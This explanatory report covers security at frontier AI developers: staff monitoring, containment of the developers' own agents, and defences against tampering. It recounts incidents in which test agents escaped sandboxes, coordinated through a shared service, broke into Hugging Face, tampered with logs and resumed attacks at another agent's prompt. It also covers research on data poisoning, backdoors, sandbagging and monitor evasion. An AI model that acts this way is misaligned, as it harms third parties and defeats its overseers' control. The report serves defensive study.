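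A developer has a legitimate reason to look for people who leak algorithmic insights. But an employee who tells a regulator or a journalist about a safety problem leaves much the same traces as someone who sells secrets, because both open sensitive documents and contact outsiders. Employees who know that a model reads their messages may decide not to raise a concern, even with a colleague.

Monitoring by AI can be less intrusive than monitoring by people. In the illustrative example, a person sees one alert a day out of ten million actions, and nobody reads the rest. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested an AI auditor that reports only violations of agreed rules and whose memory the parties can then erase. A company can also limit what the model sees. To protect the weights, the model needs to see the commands people run on the servers that hold them, but not people's private conversations.

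These replies are convincing only while the company keeps to the limits, because the people who control the model can quickly switch it from looking for stolen weights to looking for critics of management. A developer could reduce this risk by telling staff exactly which data the model reads, keeping a permanent record of every search, and letting somebody outside the security team and management inspect that record. It could also exclude messages to regulators, lawyers and an internal safety hotline from monitoring. A thief might use these channels to send out a document, so the company would still have to limit the size of attachments.

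## Containing a developer's own AI agents

A developer's own AI agents can do as much damage as a disloyal employee, and they work much faster. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers while being tested on how well they could attack software. To measure this accurately, the companies had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using a model for hacking, and relied on sandboxes to keep the attacks away from real systems.

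### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

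| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left messages for one another in the package service and used it to get online | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders of incident response did not know how significant it was |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
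| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' shared login and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got online again and found leaked Hugging Face logins | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Investigated an alert on 19 July, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

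At Hugging Face the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not at first know who was behind the attack, and that its defenders used an open-weight model because an American model's safeguards got in their way.

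Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had worked out how to produce the hidden codes anyway, but they expected the scoring program to reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent got its code, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

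OpenAI set the scope of this review, which left out the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster and the company's response. For information on these, outsiders depend on OpenAI and advisers it hired, such as the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

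OpenAI reported a separate escape the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got online and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, then returned it to internal use with better safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the gap between the incident and its disclosure at ten weeks or more.

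### Anthropic's test environments were open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its tests of hacking ability the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three happened in test environments from Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the white paper on confidential computing with Anthropic. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so they did not need to escape from anything.

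- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

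Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million with such signs, and found no other case as serious. METR agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information.

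The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

### Which protections failed

Both companies protected models under test less well than models in ordinary use. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents but did not monitor these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and nobody had noticed that the configuration was wrong.

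OpenAI had cut the direct connection to the internet but left an indirect one through the package service. Many sandboxes used the same login for that service, and agents could see one another's activity there, which made the message board possible.

OpenAI's staff also had warnings. The internal team saw unusual activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the one on 5 July came six days before. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring.

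Limits on outbound data volume would not have stopped any of this, because an agent can break into a company by sending a few kilobytes of commands.

### The tools that followed

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules, and it follows them too. A tester should:

1. run the test in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, which runs elsewhere, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox
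2. check this configuration before every test
3. have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox
4. confirm that the task has a solution
5. state in the instructions which systems the model may attack and what it may do to them
6. monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the test if the model goes beyond its scope

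Impossible tasks are dangerous because an agent that cannot solve a task as intended starts to look for another way. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as commands, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the sandbox. Its own models had been told that they had no internet access, and when they reached real systems, they treated those systems as part of the simulation.

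For each test that needs internet access, Anthropic will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

For live monitoring, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Using the classifier in training is harder, because a model that is penalised every time the classifier flags something may learn to hide its behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the version used in training so that it does not encourage evasion.

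Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program can reach only the destinations that somebody has approved. This helps guard against theft as well as escapes. But a program may be able to get around the rule if an approved service can itself reach the internet, as OpenAI's package service could.

OpenAI's changes follow similar lines.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
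|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Offline by default for tests of hacking ability; stronger isolation for the riskiest | A separate virtual machine for risky code; no package service |
| Outgoing traffic | Blocked by default on computing clusters | A short list of approved destinations, enforced by two independent layers of controls |
| Live monitoring | Blocks the action and ends the test automatically | Reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, who can end the run |
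| Pauses | Outside tests of hacking ability, and for several weeks the riskier kinds of training | Training of its latest models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results |
| Staff | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy; some researchers also moved | Staff moved to security and safety; no number given |

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep going for up to an hour. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI is therefore working on automatic shutdown, and also on a tool that can stop every test of a given kind at once.

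Anthropic began its staffing effort in early April, mostly because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, rather than in response to the incidents. Product teams paused most new features, and teams could return to their earlier work only after meeting strict security criteria. Most had done so by early summer. The effort also produced the default block on outgoing traffic. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

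### Permissions for one agent and one task

An offline sandbox works for a test because the agent needs nothing from outside. Agents that do a developer's daily work need code, logs and servers, so the company has to decide what each of them may access. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing. Such a system gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, limits its access to what the task requires, and keeps a log that the agent cannot alter.

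Suppose an engineer asks an agent at 10:00 to find out why last night's training run stopped. An identity service registers the agent as working for that engineer and issues it a credential, valid until 11:00, to read one folder of logs and write one report. If the agent used the engineer's own login, it could open everything the engineer can, and the records would attribute its actions to the engineer.

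The agent opens the logs through a gateway, which checks the credential and records each request. At 10:10 it finds that the run stopped because of a damaged file on another server, which its credential does not cover. One of the logs also contains an administrator's password that somebody left by mistake. The agent might try the password to finish its task. The server accepts only credentials that the identity service has issued, so it would refuse the password, and the gateway would alert the security team.

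The agent should ask the engineer, who can grant it read access to that one file for 15 minutes. It finishes the report at 10:25. The system then cancels the credentials and deletes the sandbox, so the next agent finds nothing to reuse.

These measures address weaknesses in OpenAI's July tests. Separate identities would have let OpenAI see which agents were misusing the package service and cut them off without stopping the rest. Deleting what agents leave behind matters because on 19 July agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the service, and used them to regain administrator rights. Expiry dates alone would not have prevented this, because one of the keys was a signing key, which lets its holder create new credentials. The identity service should therefore keep its signing keys in hardware that never releases them.

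The log also needs protection from tampering. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agents' transcripts and found that agents had tampered with about 7 per cent of them. The tampering was all small in scale and made it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors read. A gateway that writes the log avoids the problem, as long as the agent cannot take over the gateway.

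OpenAI's agents began with an ordinary login and used a flaw in the package service to make themselves administrators. A gateway or identity service for agents is therefore a good candidate for a machine-checked proof.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent may read secret code and another may publish web pages, the two can leak the code together once they can exchange messages. A developer has to treat any service that both agents can write to as a connection between them.

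### What later incidents show

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

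Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several other cases. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Other models got public data without paying the fee or worked around limits on their web tools.

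These cases show a gap in the August measures more than a failure of them. The new rules for testers covered tests of hacking ability, while the models had live internet access for ordinary web tasks. The false tip dates from 18 July, before the rules existed. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. But a researcher was using one model for internal work when it obtained the fee-only data, and a ban on internet access during tests would not cover such work.

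Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. This is weak evidence, because the company already knew what the tools had to catch. A better test would use violations staged by people who had not seen the tools.

Slow detection makes it hard to judge the tools by counting incidents. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model had sent it. The January incident took about seven months to come to light. OpenAI apologised in September for an agent's break-in to an Australian health data portal, as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports. The break-in had happened in June. It may be well into 2027 before the incident record shows how the August tools performed.

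Companies also decide which cases to look for. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved.

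### Whether well-behaved models would need containing

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. By September it had changed its view. When its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own continued the attack in most replays.

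Findings from Anthropic and OpenAI support the view that containment is a stopgap and that the real remedy is better training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did not behave as badly. OpenAI found that agents probed its infrastructure increasingly often during one training run because doing so sometimes earned a reward. It now rewards models that recognise an impossible task and stop. Sandboxes do not change what a model tries to do, and they may not hold models much more capable than today's.

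But a well-behaved agent can still make mistakes. The agent that submitted a form while waiting for a confirmation page seems to have been trying to follow its instructions. A malicious employee could also use a well-behaved agent to steal. And a developer cannot know how a new model behaves before testing it, so the tests have to be safe even if the model is not. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

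The risk also depends on the number of runs. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 runs found six that had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. If better training made such behaviour a hundred times rarer, ten million runs in environments that were no better contained would still produce about four cases. Progress so far is much smaller than a hundredfold reduction. In a simulated test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

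Containment also depends partly on how models behave. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but the monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Groups of agents add another difficulty. One of OpenAI's agents identified attacking Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused, but resumed after another agent posted "GO".

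When testing an agent, a developer can rely mainly on containment, because an agent in an offline sandbox can do little damage. But an agent that maintains a company's servers can delete the wrong files without crossing any boundary, so the developer has to rely much more on the model's judgement.

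## Guarding training data, code and models against tampering

A developer that relies on a model's judgement also has to trust the data and code that produced it. Theft can show up in network traffic, but a sabotaged model may pass its tests, serve customers well and misbehave only when a particular phrase or situation comes up. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and its cue a trigger. Sabotage can also slightly reduce a model's quality, or distort an experiment so that the safety team draws the wrong conclusion.

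### Where tampering can enter

Many people handle a model before anyone uses it, and each stage gives a saboteur a different way to tamper with it. Checkpoints are snapshots of a model that a developer saves during training.

| Point of entry | Example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents written to teach a model a hidden behaviour | Anyone who publishes on the web; a contractor who writes examples |
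| Training code | A changed line that skips some safety examples | An engineer, an intruder using an engineer's account, a coding agent |
| Stored checkpoints | An altered copy in place of the real one | An administrator, or an intruder who can write to the storage |
| Outside software | A malicious update to a library that the training code uses | The library's maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account |
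| Evaluation results | A report that omits the tests a model failed | A researcher or a research agent |

Coding agents could tamper with code without breaking in, because changing code is their job. Transformer reports that by June 2026 Claude had written over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

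So far there is little sign of agents planting backdoors unprompted. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) cites tests in which no model spontaneously sabotaged safety research, although some models continued sabotage that the testers had started. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed less of its coding work when the task was framed as safety research, sometimes without saying that it was holding back. A developer is therefore more likely to encounter quiet underperformance today than a planted backdoor, but both would go through the same code reviews.

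### How few documents are enough

Training data is the entry point outsiders can reach most easily, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models fairly safe. For example, supplying 0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens would require getting about 155,000 documents of typical length into the collection.

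Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were supposed to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

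The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. In fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on selected examples, success also depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

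Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor that triggers a more complex behaviour than writing gibberish might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, answered part of that question a year later. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training data of three small models, then trained the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, survived this later training. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt containing the trigger. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, at least one attempt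 produced the command for 13 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. With the other trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general ability tests, so such tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, and results from three sizes are weak evidence of what would happen in a frontier model. Hu and colleagues also used about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues needed. But the attack still worked occasionally when they cut the share of poison to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' study. *SilentCall* (2026) likewise found that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters in agents built on open-weight models.

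### Following one checkpoint

Provenance records are signed histories of where data, code or a model came from and what was done to it. In a complete system, they would accompany a checkpoint through five stages:

1. **Data.** A program calculates a hash of every file in the dataset, so any later change to a file will show. The data team signs the list of hashes.
2. **Code.** An engineer or an agent proposes a change to the training program, and somebody else reviews it. A build system then assembles the program from the reviewed code and signs a record of the source and outside libraries it used.
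3. **Training.** The job starts only if the data and program match the signed records. Servers that support attestation also sign a statement of the code they are running. Whenever the job saves a checkpoint, it signs the checkpoint's hash together with those of the data, the program and the previous checkpoint.
4. **Model file.** When training ends, a tool hashes the weights, the settings and the other files that belong to the model, puts the hashes into one list called a manifest, and signs the manifest.
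5. **Deployment.** Before a server loads the model, it checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on an approved list. It then recalculates the hashes of the files on its disk and refuses to load the model if any of them differ.

The last two stages follow *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. It recommends a single manifest because separately signed files can become inconsistent with one another. For very large files, it suggests hashing portions in parallel. A machine reading one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes to read a terabyte, while a hundred such machines sharing the work would take ten seconds.

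A signature can support narrow or broad claims about a model. The narrowest is that a file has a particular hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim adds a result such as a test score. In each case, the signature ties the claim to an identity, and whoever uses the model has to decide whether to trust that identity.

CoSAI points out that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and a signature made only at publication would then cover the altered version. The developer should therefore sign the model file as soon as it exists and again at publication.

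Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) at Intel Labs built a prototype called Atlas that collects such records from training to deployment. It uses trusted hardware and transparency logs, which are lists designed so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

### Who uses the standards

Two open standards cover much of this chain. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) sets out how to record the way software was built and how its source code changed. The Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, covers model files. Staff of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first full version of the signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025) and presented the specification two months later (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the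 OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the specification (OpenSSF, *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore*, 2025). For Google's internal systems, the company's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes combining SLSA with Binary Authorization for Borg, a check on which programs may run on its servers.

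NVIDIA's and Kaggle's signatures mainly protect people who download models. A frontier developer that keeps its weights on its own servers would need the same checks internally, and there is little public evidence of how complete those checks are. According to the description of an October 2026 talk at an OpenSSF (2026) event, models remain outside the established frameworks, and the gaps include unverifiable training environments and unsigned model files.

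Anthropic reports in the October update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it now signs all token traffic inside its systems and has built a prototype that checks whether the answers customers get come from a specific set of weights. The signing has caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These records would contain the material for most of the five stages, but the company has not said that each checkpoint will carry a signed history.

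### What a signature leaves open

Signing a dataset does not detect poisoning that occurred before it was signed. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 poisoned documents and the developer's software collects them. The developer hashes them with the rest of the data, signs the list of hashes and trains on exactly the data it signed. Every later check succeeds even though the model has a backdoor.

| Tampering | What the checks would show |
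|---|---|
| Somebody swaps a checkpoint in storage | The hash differs, and the server refuses to load it |
| Somebody trains with an unreviewed program | The program has no valid record, and the job does not start |
| The dataset contains poisoned web pages | Everything matches |
| A reviewer approves a harmful line of code | Everything matches, and the record names the reviewer |
| An intruder signs an altered model with a stolen key | Everything matches until the developer withdraws the key |
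| A researcher signs a report that omits failed tests | Everything matches |

Developers can make stolen keys less useful by signing with certificates that expire quickly, as the open-source system Sigstore does. CoSAI warns about long-lived keys, citing the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders got malicious code into signed updates of widely used network software.

The records also help after tampering they could not prevent. A developer that finds poisoned documents a year later can look up every model trained on them and the last checkpoint from before the documents entered training. Without the records, it might have to distrust every model from that year.

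### Repeating parts of the training

An independent team can check that a training run followed its records by repeating part of it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a version for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, and a developer could use it to check its own staff's training runs. The training team records a hash of each step, saves a checkpoint of the run's complete state every few steps, and then seals the records so that it cannot change them. The auditor waits until the records are sealed before choosing steps at random. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the preceding checkpoint, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the sealed record.

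The comparison works only if repeating the calculation gives exactly the same result, without the rounding differences that AI chips normally produce. With suitable settings, Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their auditor also caught a false record they had planted. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the settings and record-keeping made training 13 to 50 per cent slower. The same slowdown would add roughly $10 million to $39 million to a run that cost as much as GPT-4's estimated $78 million, not including the cost of repeating steps for the audit.

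An auditor who repeats only a sample can easily miss a small change. In a run of 200 steps of which the auditor repeats ten, the chance of choosing an altered step is:

- 5 per cent if the saboteur altered one step
- 23 per cent if the saboteur altered five
- 41 per cent if the saboteur altered ten

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered step, the auditor would have to repeat 180 of the 200.

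Another test needs much less computing than repeating the training, as little as 1.3 per cent of the original amount. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data that supposedly came right before it, the record is probably false. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so it would probably miss 250 poisoned documents among some 155 million. Repeating the training would not expose poisoned documents in the recorded data either, because the auditor would reproduce the backdoor. Xia and colleagues leave this case out of their scope.

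*Open-1B* (2026) describes a model released with its training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that anyone can repeat any part of the training run on ordinary computers. The drawbacks of this openness were that the core calculations ran several times slower than usual and the team trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model. A frontier developer could not publish its data and code without giving away its algorithmic insights, but it could hand them to a data centre that all parties trust. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this would allow outsiders to verify practically every property of a run.

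### Searching the data

Auditing the data addresses gaps left by signatures and repeated training. At RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, an AI model could read all 260 billion tokens in the largest training run by Souly and colleagues for less than $1.3 million. A frontier model's dataset is many times larger, but using a smaller model to read it would cost less per token.

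False alarms matter much less here than in monitoring staff, because the developer can delete every flagged document without investigating it. If the filter wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, the developer would lose about 15,500 of the 155 million documents, or 0.01 per cent of its data. The filter can also miss some poisoned documents. In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so removing 60 per cent of the 250 would have stopped that attack.

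An attacker can respond to filtering by publishing more documents and making them look ordinary. Hu and colleagues note that poisoned text written as plain prose is hard for a filter to recognise, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data. Filtering is still worth doing because it means an attacker must place more documents, but a developer cannot assume that a filtered dataset is clean.

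Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data it uses in the later stages of training against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. It found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and when it recently repeated the check on a sample of training data, it again flagged nothing. These results are reassuring only if the reviewers would have noticed a problem. A developer can test this by planting problematic examples and counting how many the reviewers catch.

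### Testing the finished model

Several teams have run blind exercises in which the testers did not know what the other side had planted. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train five models. Two hid some of their ability in tests, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead the testers. After 160 hours, the testing team had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. After another 80 hours in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

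In a more encouraging result, training the underperforming models on a single correct example of the task restored their full ability. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it did not reliably identify the models that were underperforming deliberately. A developer that wants to know what a model can do may not need to tell them apart, because it can train every model this way before testing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that the underperformance they planted may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model develops by itself.

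In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5 per cent of runs, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. With that tool, the auditor found up to 87 per cent of behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions. The tool helped far less when models had learned from demonstrations, and a saboteur can choose the training method. The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the study did not measure false alarms.

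Scanners built to find backdoors have done better under narrower conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. The backdoors always produced the same output, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. The test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean ones until the researchers corrected for differences in training settings.

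Another method gives auditors clues about a hidden behaviour without confirming that it exists. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers recovered phrases close to a model's trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour.

Evaluation results and research are even harder to audit. In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, a researcher completed ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors had 90 minutes for each project, with full records of the work and AI assistants, and could run experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They fully identified 17 per cent of the planted flaws.

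The best AI models probably did better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked such pairs correctly 73 per cent of the time and fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws. Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report, but 13 of the 33 flaws were still not fully identified. The saboteur already knew the true result from the honest version, which an agent might not. Targeted sabotage is harder without that knowledge, because researchers who tried to predict the results in advance were fully correct only about 40 per cent of the time.

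These rates are too low to justify trusting a model because it passed an audit or condemning one because it failed. If 1 per cent of research projects were sabotaged, Shenoy and colleagues calculate that only about 1.6 per cent of the projects their human auditors flagged would have been sabotaged. Audits can help a developer decide what to check more closely. For example, a separate team could repeat the important experiments that look most suspicious.

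### Prevention, detection and the published standards

Prevention is the more dependable defence against swapped checkpoints, unreviewed programs and altered model files, because a hash comparison is easy to run and shows definitively whether a file matches the approved version. Developers can run these checks with existing software. Against poisoned data, and against people or agents who misuse their permission to make changes, they have to combine weaker measures: filtering, a second reviewer, planted test cases and audits. If agents write most of the code, the reviewer should be a person or another developer's model, since two copies of one model may share a hidden goal.

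Security standards for frontier developers cover tampering less than theft. RAND's security levels focus on secrecy, and the level 5 draft, which does cover integrity, offers no reliable way to detect poisoned data. SLSA and the model-signing specification are meant to prevent tampering, but they record how something was made and cannot show whether its contents are harmful. Companies' own plans are starting to go further. Anthropic, for example, now defines the aim of its security work as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models.

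RAND's five classes of attacker would also be a poor fit for sabotage. Ranking attackers by money, people and time makes sense for a theft that requires breaking through several defences in a row. But an amateur with a $1,000 budget could publish 250 documents on the web, though nobody has publicly shown that so few would be enough to poison a frontier model. A scale for sabotage would have to start from the access an attacker already has, and everyone has some access through the web.

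## Who should build the tools, pay for them and use them

Many tools that could protect a frontier developer exist only as prototypes, proposals or standards that nobody fully meets, and no company or government can pursue all of them at once. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 paper for which Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, is probably the most systematic public attempt to choose among them.

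### What the experts put first

The team invited 30 people to an initial interview, and five accepted. It used those interviews to list 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, and the researchers merged the duplicates, which left 68. Each expert rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find in public sources.

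Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted the five grades to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one expert's 5 counts as much as ten experts' 4s. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a problem contributes equally, so a newcomer to a field with nine existing projects gets credit for a tenth of the value.

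| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
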